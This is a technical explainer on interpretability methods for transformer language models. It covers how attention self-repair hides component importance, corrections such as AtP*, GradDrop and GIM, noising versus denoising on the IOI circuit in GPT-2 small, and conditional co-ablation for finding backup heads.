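$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} s_j s_k\,g_k = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

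The second step holds because the other weights sum to $1 - s_j$. A pair of positions contributes to the gradient only if both have noticeable weight and their sensitivities differ. In the example, the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 0. For the first score, the second position contributes nothing because $g_1 = g_2$, and the third because its weight is zero. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the logit's sensitivity to the first weight is 1.

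Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so the paper proves a bound. Suppose that every position with a weight above some threshold $\epsilon$ has the same sensitivity. Then for each of those positions

$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k:\, s_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

The gradient shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does. For example, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the gradient for the first score is $0.49 \times 0.02 \times 1$, or about 0.01.

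To see how often this happens, the paper searched the top 1% of attention weights by estimated importance for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal sensitivities. Such cases appeared in every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset. The paper's comparison of joint and separate ablations, mentioned earlier, uses these cases and confirms that the mechanism operates in real models. It doesn't show what fraction of attention is affected, because the search selected cases where the theory predicts compensation.

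### AtP\*: estimating ordinary ablations more accurately

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\* to fix two situations in which attribution patching misses components with a large effect.

#### Recomputing the softmax

The first problem arises when a head's attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of it goes to one position. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second, so the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If a new key lowers the first score by 10, that weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of softmax at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so a linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.003.

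AtP\* therefore computes the attention weights that the new query or key would produce, rather than estimating them with the gradient. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, this change accounted for most of the improvement for attention components.

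This correction doesn't reveal the importance that attention self-repair hides. In the three-position example, recomputing the softmax without the first score changes the weights by −0.5, +0.5 and 0. Multiplying these changes by the sensitivities of 1, 1 and 0 and adding the results gives zero. Zero is correct for AtP\*, which aims to estimate the effect of replacing one component, including any compensation.

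#### Dropping one layer's gradient at a time

The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and later components repair 0.90, for a total effect of −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the repair by 10%, it gives +0.99, and the estimated total is −0.01, which is ten times too small. Strong self-repair thus makes a component harder to find because it both reduces the component's real ablation effect and makes the estimate of that effect less reliable.

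Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, is a kind of dropout in the backward pass, although it is systematic and not random. For each of the model's $L$ layers, they set the gradient through that layer's output to zero and estimate every component's effect again. This is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean output. They then combine the estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$ for a given prompt pair:

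$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_\ell\right|$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but dropping the component's own layer always gives zero, which is why they divide by $L - 1$.

In a ten-layer model where one later layer does all the repair, dropping that layer gives 1.00 in the example above, and dropping any of the eight others gives 0.01. The score is the average, $1.08/9 = 0.12$, which is well above the original estimate of 0.01 and close to the true size of 0.10. This is partly luck, because with 32 layers the score would be 0.04. GradDrop is better suited to keeping such components on the list of candidates than to measuring their effect.

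There is some evidence that self-repair causes the cancellation. Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop had raised from very low rankings. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. But the third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

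GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many when intermediate results are reused. It helps less when estimates are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which components to ablate first, then ablating those components. The ablations show which components were wrongly estimated to be important, but an important component that the estimates miss may never be tested.

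### GIM: estimating what happens when several parts change

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proposes Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which is instead designed to estimate the effect of disturbing several interacting parts together, so that they can't compensate for each other. GIM makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward runs unchanged.

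Before calculating the gradient, GIM raises the softmax temperature to $T = 2$ by recomputing the attention weights from $a/T$, which spreads attention more evenly. In the earlier example, the weights change from 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The gradient for the first score rises from about 0.01 to 0.04, leaving aside a constant factor of $1/T$, because the third position now has enough weight for the gradient to reflect the effect of moving attention away from the first two. If the third weight were exactly zero, the temperature would make no difference.

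**Frozen LayerNorm.** GIM treats the scale $\sigma$ as a constant at every normalisation step, which removes the amplification term from the gradient.

GIM's gradient division step halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360 because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, and each is 180. Halving the gradient brings the estimate back to 180. This step corrects an overestimate, whereas the other two correct for compensation.

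Each change is an approximation. The temperature of 2 was chosen using one model on two datasets, and later results showed that the best value varies between models and tasks. For a component that influences only the query, the original gradient is correct, so GIM's halving gives half the true effect.

#### Results on a circuit-finding benchmark

The latest version of the paper tests GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in four models. Each method scores the connections between components. The benchmark then builds circuits from the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of connections, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the full model's logit difference survives:

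$$f(k) = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark summarises $f$ over all circuit sizes in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
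| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of connections (EAP) | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP with gradients averaged along a path between inputs (EAP-IG) | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has the highest CPR in ten of the eleven combinations of model and task. The exception is IOI in GPT-2 small, where patching every connection individually scores 2.30 and GIM scores 2.24. On CMD, GIM only ties with EAP-IG.

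A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. GIM's score of 2.13 means that its circuits produced more than twice the full model's logit difference on average, which is possible if they leave out components that suppress the answer. A high CPR therefore shows that a method can distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones, but not that the circuit behaves like the model.

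CMD penalises a circuit for overshooting, but the paper's objection is that the benchmark ignores the sign of each score when building circuits for CMD. If a method correctly gives a suppressing connection a large negative score, the benchmark adds that connection to the circuit early, which lowers $f$ and worsens the result. The objection is fair for small circuits, but the tie suggests that GIM's advantage may lie mostly in getting the signs right, as the paper acknowledges.

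#### Which changes help

The paper tests what each change contributes by removing one at a time on a task that takes less compute, scoring the words in a prompt. One measure is comprehensiveness, or how much the output falls as the highest-scoring words are removed. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69. The score fell to 0.36 without frozen LayerNorm and to 0.45 without gradient division, but was still 0.68 without the softmax change.

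The softmax correction, the paper's main new idea, usually makes the least difference. Freezing LayerNorm doesn't always help either. In Qwen-2.5 3B, unfreezing it improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, but worsened the companion measure, which removes the lowest-scoring words first, on five of six. Adding the changes to EAP one at a time also gave smaller and less consistent gains than using all three. So there is good evidence that the combination works on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it works by undoing self-repair.

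AtP\* and GIM also need different tests because they have different targets. Ablating one component at a time suits AtP\*, but it would wrongly reject the components that GIM is meant to find, because their importance shows only when their substitutes are disturbed too.

### Is normalisation part of what a component does?

Freezing normalisation makes the numbers easier to interpret, but the model normalises its residual stream every time it runs. A head's output is part of the stream whose length determines $\sigma$, so the head shrinks the contributions of other components. Removing the head also removes this effect. Pruning the head in the first example should therefore cause a loss of 0.21, not 0.5.

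A component could even affect the logits only through the scale. For example, a neuron might write in a direction perpendicular to every token's vector $w_t$. It would add nothing directly to any logit, but it would lengthen the stream and so make the model less confident. If ablating it gave a ratio of 1.05, a logit of 15 would rise to 15.75. With the scale frozen, the neuron would appear to do nothing. This role is plausible, since Ahmad and colleagues mention known "entropy neurons" that reduce a model's confidence.

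The rescaling depends as much on the ablation as on the component. In the earlier example, the same head gave a ratio of 1.04 under zero ablation and 1.02 under resample ablation, though what the head does had not changed. Rushing and Nanda came to see this part of the repair as a side effect of how ablation changes the norm of the residual stream, though they had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. This part of the repair is therefore no reason to look for a backup component.

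A single ablated run is enough to compute the logit with and without the final normalisation's rescaling. Dividing the final stream by $\tilde{\sigma}$ gives the logit with the rescaling, and dividing it by the saved $\sigma$ gives the logit without it. Separating the effects of normalisation inside the network would be harder, because freezing those steps changes what later components compute and requires another run.

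Softmax offers no equally simple option. Freezing the attention weights, as attribution graphs do, would stop redistribution but also hide any effects components have by changing those weights. GIM instead assumes that any disturbance changes all the interacting scores together. The paper calls this assumption naive and says that the right estimate depends on the causal question. GIM's higher estimate would be misleading if an intervention altered only one of two redundant keys, because the correct effect is then zero, while the ordinary gradient would be misleading if the intervention altered both. It is hard to know which case applies to a component early in the network, because the number of routes from it to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

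## Why do noising and denoising rank the same components differently?

An ablation damages part of a working run, but researchers can also repair one part of a failing run. Both approaches can use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, which changes whatever the answer depended on. Noising is a form of resample ablation that inserts a component's output from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt. Denoising inserts the component's output from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt.

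Noising and denoising are different tests rather than one test run in opposite directions. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first of 144 heads by noising and 133rd by denoising.

### Four runs and an identity

Let $Y$ be the output measure. Its first subscript stands for the prompt and its second for the component's output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
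|---|---|---|
| **Clean prompt** | $Y_{11}$ (ordinary clean run) | $Y_{10}$ (noising) |
| **Corrupted prompt** | $Y_{01}$ (denoising) | $Y_{00}$ (ordinary corrupted run) |

Each row gives one effect:

$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} \qquad\qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

Noising and denoising effects are both contributions, so a helpful component gets a positive score. Total effects used the opposite sign earlier, so a noising effect of +0.3 is a total effect of −0.3.

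Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two effects the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

It follows that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. Epidemiologists already used the same four-outcome formula under the name "mediated interaction", as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out.

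Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the identity as NIE = PIE + INT, where the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the noising effect and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising effect. "Indirect" here refers to the prompt's effect on the output through the component, not the component's effect on the output through later components. Other authors use the names differently. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines a "natural indirect effect" that is the denoising effect if the corrupted prompt is the reference, so an NIE reported in a paper may be either quantity.

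### OR gates and AND gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explained in 2024 why noising and denoising can give different results. They imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough to produce the right output, while an AND gate needs both. The corrupted prompt switches off A and B, and the researcher patches only A.

| Gate | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
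|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Noising A in the OR gate does nothing because B is still clean, and denoising A in the AND gate does nothing because B is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates and chains of dependent heads to AND gates. In their terms, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

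One example of an AND gate is a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already reflects everything before it. Denoising therefore favours components near the end of a circuit.

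Neither noising nor denoising divides the credit correctly. In the AND gate, noising credits A and B with 1 each, although together they raise the output by only 1. Denoising does the same in the OR gate. The interaction belongs to A and B jointly, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows that an analyst can count such a term as part of either the direct or the indirect effect. Noising assigns all of it to the patched component, while denoising assigns none.

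#### How interaction differs from self-repair

In the earlier worked example, A adds 1.0, N cancels 0.4 of it, and B adds 0.3 if A's output is missing. Suppose that neither A nor B adds anything on the corrupted prompt, so the corrupted logit is 0. Noising A lowers the clean logit from 0.6 to 0.3, an effect of 0.3. If N also cancels 0.4 of A's output on the corrupted prompt, denoising A raises the logit from 0 to 0.6. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which equals B's replacement in size. It leaves out the 0.4 of erasure that is lifted when A is noised, because N reduces A's contribution equally in both directions.

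Denoising gives an effect of 0.6, the same as freezing only B, but it doesn't require knowing that B is a backup.

This depends on N working on the corrupted prompt. If N can cancel A's output only on the clean prompt, denoising gives 1.0 and the interaction is −0.7, which is the full amount of self-repair. Copy-suppression heads could behave like this, because they have nothing to attend to if the corrupted prompt doesn't contain the word they suppress.

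### Why every component has something to interact with

The two effects can differ even in a transformer without a dedicated backup, because the residual stream carries information from the prompt around every component. For an attention head, this bypass includes the stream entering its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Noising leaves the bypass clean, while denoising leaves it corrupted.

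Let $c$ be the component's clean output and $b$ the clean bypass, with $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{b}$ their corrupted values. Everything later depends only on their sum, so the output is some function $\Psi$ of that sum:

$$Y_{11} = \Psi(b + c), \quad Y_{10} = \Psi(b + \tilde{c}), \quad Y_{01} = \Psi(\tilde{b} + c), \quad Y_{00} = \Psi(\tilde{b} + \tilde{c})$$

If $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, changing $\tilde{c}$ to $c$ adds the same amount whatever the bypass carries. The interaction is then zero. It is also zero if the corruption changes only the component or only the bypass. Otherwise it depends on the curvature of $\Psi$, which comes from attention, MLPs and normalisation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

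$$\text{interaction} = \delta_c^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_b, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \lVert\delta_c\rVert\, \lVert\delta_b\rVert\, \max \lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

where $\delta_c = c - \tilde{c}$ and $\delta_b = b - \tilde{b}$. The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four streams, and the maximum is over the same region.

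A one-dimensional example is $\Psi(z) = z^2$, with both corrupted values at 0, $c = 1$ and $b = 3$. The clean output is 16. Noising the component gives 9, so its noising effect is 7. Denoising it raises the output from 0 to 1, so its denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is 6. Halving $c$ and $b$ reduces the interaction to 1.5, a quarter of its previous size. More distant prompts therefore allow a larger disagreement, although the bound doesn't guarantee one.

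The heads in GPT-2 small's last layer fit this account. Only one MLP and the final normalisation come after them, and the three last-layer heads in the IOI circuit have interactions of 0.002 to 0.021 logits. Head 9.9, two layers earlier, has an interaction of −2.281 logits.

The interaction was also small in a study of gender bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, changed "she" to "he" in short sentences and measured how the change affected GPT-2 small's predictions through individual attention heads. For the top heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. The sum is exact when the noising and denoising effects are equal. Changing a single word and patching only attention weights may have kept the disturbance small enough for the model to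 behave almost linearly.

### The IOI heads under both operations

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt used the same template as the clean one but had new names, none of them repeated. The table shows average effects on the logit difference for half of the circuit's 26 heads, with each head's rank in brackets, from most helpful to most harmful.

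| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | −0.443 | +0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.309 (5) | −0.132 | +0.177 (15) |
| 10.1 | Backup | +0.257 (6) | −0.146 | +0.110 (21) |
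| 9.0 | Backup | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | +0.021 | −0.828 (143) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

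Noising head 9.9 has only about a ninth of the effect of denoising it. For head 9.6, the noising effect has the wrong sign. Corrupting this name mover raises the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that the head harms the task. Heimersheim and Nanda expected noising to still reveal a component that has a backup, because compensation is usually incomplete, but that expectation fails here. Ranking by absolute effect would put 9.6 in ninth place, but the researcher would still get its role wrong.

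The four backups in the table are the ones Wang and colleagues found to resemble name movers. Noising moves them from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. This matters less in practice than it may appear, because only head 9.0 falls outside the top 26, the size of the published circuit.

The denoising effects of the three name movers add up to 4.48, more than the whole logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured with prompts from the same generator, so these effects aren't shares of the model's clean output. One likely reason is that "Mary" doesn't appear in the corrupted prompt, so the negative name movers can't attend to it and suppress it. Denoising then measures what a name mover can add without that suppression.

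These are averages over prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its average size, so the ranking for a single prompt could be quite different.

### Why denoising isn't a cure

Noising can hide name movers, but ranking heads by denoising instead misses most of the heads that determine which name to copy. The circuit contains nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks them between 19th and 139th, with only head 5.5 in the top 26.

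These heads depend on the rest of the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring the signal that a name is repeated may change where the name movers attend, but they can't copy a name that isn't there. These heads therefore have denoising effects close to zero, and nearly all of their noising effect is interaction, as in an AND gate.

S-inhibition heads behave similarly, though less uniformly. Three of the four still rank between 7th and 10th by denoising, but their effects are only 0.13 to 0.25, compared with 0.51 to 0.99 by noising.

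### How the corrupted prompt changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between noising and denoising ranged from 0.996 (almost the same order) to 0.10 (almost unrelated) across the tasks and models they tested. The choice of corrupted prompt is one reason for the difference.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) applied denoising to IOI with a narrower corruption, changing only the second "John" to "Mary". This gives a valid IOI prompt with the opposite answer. Across 500 prompts, they counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Denoising detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, nearly the reverse of its ranking with unrelated names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads can now affect the output because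 both names are still in the prompt. The name movers are harder to detect because the corrupted run contains a working IOI circuit, including heads that can compensate.

With this kind of name swap, Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that the average interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings nearly match. A symmetry explains why. Denoising the original pair puts the "Mary" activation into the "John" run. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns the same patch into noising. It also flips the sign of the logit difference, because the right answer is now "John", so the two effects are equal. If a dataset contains every pair in both directions, the average noising and denoising effects must therefore match.

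This agreement can occur even if the model is far from linear, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of the interaction, so large interactions on individual pairs can average to zero. The ranking can also be incomplete. With the name swap, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the swap doesn't remove the need to detect one.

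The corrupted prompt therefore determines which property the experiment traces. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring what a component tracks, and a wide range of changes for checking a whole circuit. They also observe that narrow changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' account explains this for components that form AND gates. When the change is narrow, more of the other inputs are already in place when the researcher denoises, so less of the component's effect depends on interaction.

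### Report the interaction or remove it?

Heimersheim and Nanda's account gives a reason to run both noising and denoising tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) supports their advice, since showing that a component can change the output doesn't show that the model needs it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) builds circuits from both operations for a similar reason.

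Real heads are rarely perfect gates, so the newer analysis measures how much noising and denoising disagree, in logits, and calls this the interaction. The interaction also covers heads that fit neither gate, such as the negative name movers. One of these, head 10.7, has a positive interaction, like an induction head, but its denoising effect is −1.614. The rest of the clean run makes head 10.7 less harmful, whereas it makes the induction head useful. Classifying a head therefore requires its denoising effect as well as the sign of its interaction.

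Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. A large interaction is a sign that a component's score depends on the prompt or on other components, and that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. Measuring it takes one extra patched run per component, since all components share the clean and corrupted runs.

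They take this position from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object to treating the interaction as a statistical nuisance. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, so reflux works through an interaction. In another, radiation damages the gonads permanently, and the damage can cause infertility after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. Removing the interaction from the reflux case would remove the mechanism, much as denoising removes the induction heads from the IOI ranking.

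A description of each component that holds regardless of the others still has to account for interactions between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept this, but say that only methods that search through combinations of components are guaranteed to account for them, and that such a search is impractical for current models.

A head's interaction score also doesn't show what the head interacts with. All four backups have negative interactions, but for three of them, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, the noising effect hardly changes when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate the name movers as well. These three heads' negative interactions must therefore come mainly from something in the bypass other than duplication of the name movers. One candidate is suppression of "Mary" on the clean prompt.

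## How can backups that one-at-a-time ablation misses be found?

A researcher has to ablate components together to find out which ones stand in for each other. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and some backups may matter only when three or more other heads are missing. Testing every combination is impossible, so each method needs a way to choose which heads to ablate together.

### Why a silent backup can look irrelevant

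It would be cheaper to find backups by studying the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail. A simplified version of their proof uses three heads. P is the primary head, B is its backup, and Z is a head that nothing reads. Each outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and the logit is

$$\text{logit} = p + (1 - p)\,b$$

where $p$ and $b$ are the outputs of P and B. This is an OR gate, since the logit is 1 if either head is working.

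| | B | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the logit with respect to the output | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when ablated alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss when ablated after P | 1 | 0 |

The slope for B is $1 - p$, which is zero while P is working. B and Z therefore match on the first three rows, so any score calculated from those rows, including single ablation and attribution patching, must give them the same value. Only the last row, which requires ablating P, distinguishes the backup B from the irrelevant head Z.

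The proof covers a backup that contributes nothing in the clean run. Real backups are easier to detect, because the eight in the IOI circuit already contribute a little there. The proof also assumes that a score uses only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. A score that compares heads with one another, or uses their attention patterns, might still distinguish B from Z.

### Joint effects as sums of interactions

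In the same OR gate, ablating P alone costs nothing because B is still working, and ablating B alone costs nothing because P is. Ablating both costs 1. The two single effects sum to 0, so the whole loss is an interaction between P and B:

$$I(P, B) = L(P, B) - L(P) - L(B) = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$$

Here $L$ is the loss from ablating the heads in brackets. In an AND gate, ablating either head alone gives a loss of 1, and so does ablating both, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. These signs are reversed for a single component's interaction with the rest of the prompt, which was negative for an OR gate.

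With more heads there are more interactions. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer, ablating one or two of them costs nothing, and ablating all three costs 1. Every pairwise interaction is zero and the loss belongs to the three heads jointly. In general, the interaction of a set $T$ is what remains of its joint loss after subtracting the contributions of all its smaller subsets:

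$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\, L(A), \qquad L(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I(T)$$

Gong et al. and Vaidyanathan et al. both derive this expansion for ablations. It is exact, but it has $2^n - 1$ terms for a set of $n$ heads. That is 2,047 terms for the three name movers and eight backups together, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads.

A researcher looking for backups doesn't need every term separately. Let $S$ be the set of primary heads and $u$ a candidate backup. The loss from ablating $u$ after $S$ is

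$$L(S \cup \{u\}) - L(S) = L(u) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

The final sum contains every interaction between the candidate $u$ and the primary heads. For three name movers it has seven terms, but the researcher can get the total by comparing the effects of ablating $u$ with and without the name movers present. The researcher can't tell from the total which name movers are involved, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

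### Conditional co-ablation step by step

Gong and colleagues turn this comparison into a ranking of heads:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate on its own and measure the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate in turn, and measure the change from the logits saved in step 3.
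5. Subtract the size of each candidate's first change from the size of its second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the earlier worked example, A adds 1.0 to the logit, N cancels 0.4 of it, and B adds 0.3 only if A is missing. With A as the primary set, ablating B changes the logit by 0 before A is ablated and by 0.3 after, so B's effect grows by 0.3. Ablating N changes the logit by 0.4 before A is ablated and by 0 after, so N's effect shrinks. The ranking therefore correctly puts B above N, whereas the freeze test of repair gave both a positive score.

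The actual method measures the change in every token's logit, not just one. If $v_t$ is the change for token $t$ and $p_t$ is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_t p_t\, v_t$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Raising every logit equally gives zero, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities alone. Changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer, but the measure also ignores whether a head helps or harms it.

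For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 passes over the prompts in addition to the clean run. Testing each candidate separately with each of the three name movers would take 567 passes and still miss interactions among three or four heads. On a single GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

### How well it finds the documented IOI backups

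Gong and colleagues tested the method by taking the three name movers as the primary set and checking where the eight documented backups ranked among the other 141 heads. The table gives each score's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. GradDrop is the part of AtP\* that drops one layer's gradient at a time.

| Score | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
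| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Conditional co-ablation scores 0.941. Most of its advantage comes from comparing two states of the model, because the same comparison raises AtP\* from 0.665 to 0.938. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers works less well, since heads that were important all along still rank highly. The 0.665 for AtP\* on the intact model is uncertain because an earlier version of the paper reported 0.815 for the same baseline. The size of the improvement may therefore depend on how the researcher runs the baseline.

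Ranking by the difference between the two effects gives an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight documented backups appear in the top eight and about six in the top twenty. Dividing the second effect by the first scores higher, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty, although the two rankings don't differ significantly. Gong and colleagues keep the subtraction because the expansion into interactions applies directly to the difference in effects, subtraction avoids dividing by first effects close to zero, and they could use it unchanged on other circuits.

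Choosing the right heads to remove matters more than how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. Using these sets as the primary set instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Using only one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94.

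That last result depends on the backups responding gradually, as the IOI backups do when they begin to respond before all the name movers have been removed. If any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer, removing one won't make either of the others look more important, because the model can still produce the answer with only one of them.

#### Two scores that work without an ablation

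Two simpler scores also find the documented backups. One is co-activation, the correlation across prompts between the size of a head's output and the sizes of the name movers' outputs. It reaches 0.93 in the intact model. The other is how strongly a head attends to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, which reaches 0.96. Neither contradicts the proof, because co-activation compares heads and the attention score uses knowledge of what name movers do.

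These scores find heads that resemble the name movers, but a head can resemble them without replacing them. The negative name movers, for example, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Resemblance would also be less useful in a circuit whose backups work differently from the heads they replace, and for most circuits nobody knows what attention pattern to look for.

The benchmark is small and partly arbitrary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues labelled a head a backup if its direct effect on the logit difference passed a 2% cut-off after they removed the name movers, a choice that Wang and colleagues themselves called arbitrary. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution grows gives an AUC of 0.971, which is hardly surprising because this score closely follows the one that produced the labels. Some of the "false positives" in any of these rankings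 may be backups that fell below the cut-off.

### Results on other circuits and models

No other circuit has a documented list of individual backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used two indirect tests. The first compared conditional growth with the freeze test, which measures how much further the output falls when a head can't respond to the damage. They used four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) and three kinds of prompt for each.

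The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was about 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The 95% interval for the average, 0.047 to 0.201, excludes zero, so conditional growth contains some information about which heads do the repairing, but it would be a poor substitute for measuring the repair.

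Part of the disagreement may arise because the freeze test gives zero to every head that runs before or alongside the ablated ones, while conditional growth can give those heads almost any value. The two also measure different things. A head's ablation effect can grow because the head has started doing more, or because the model now depends more on what the head was already doing, and only the first would appear as repair in the freeze test.

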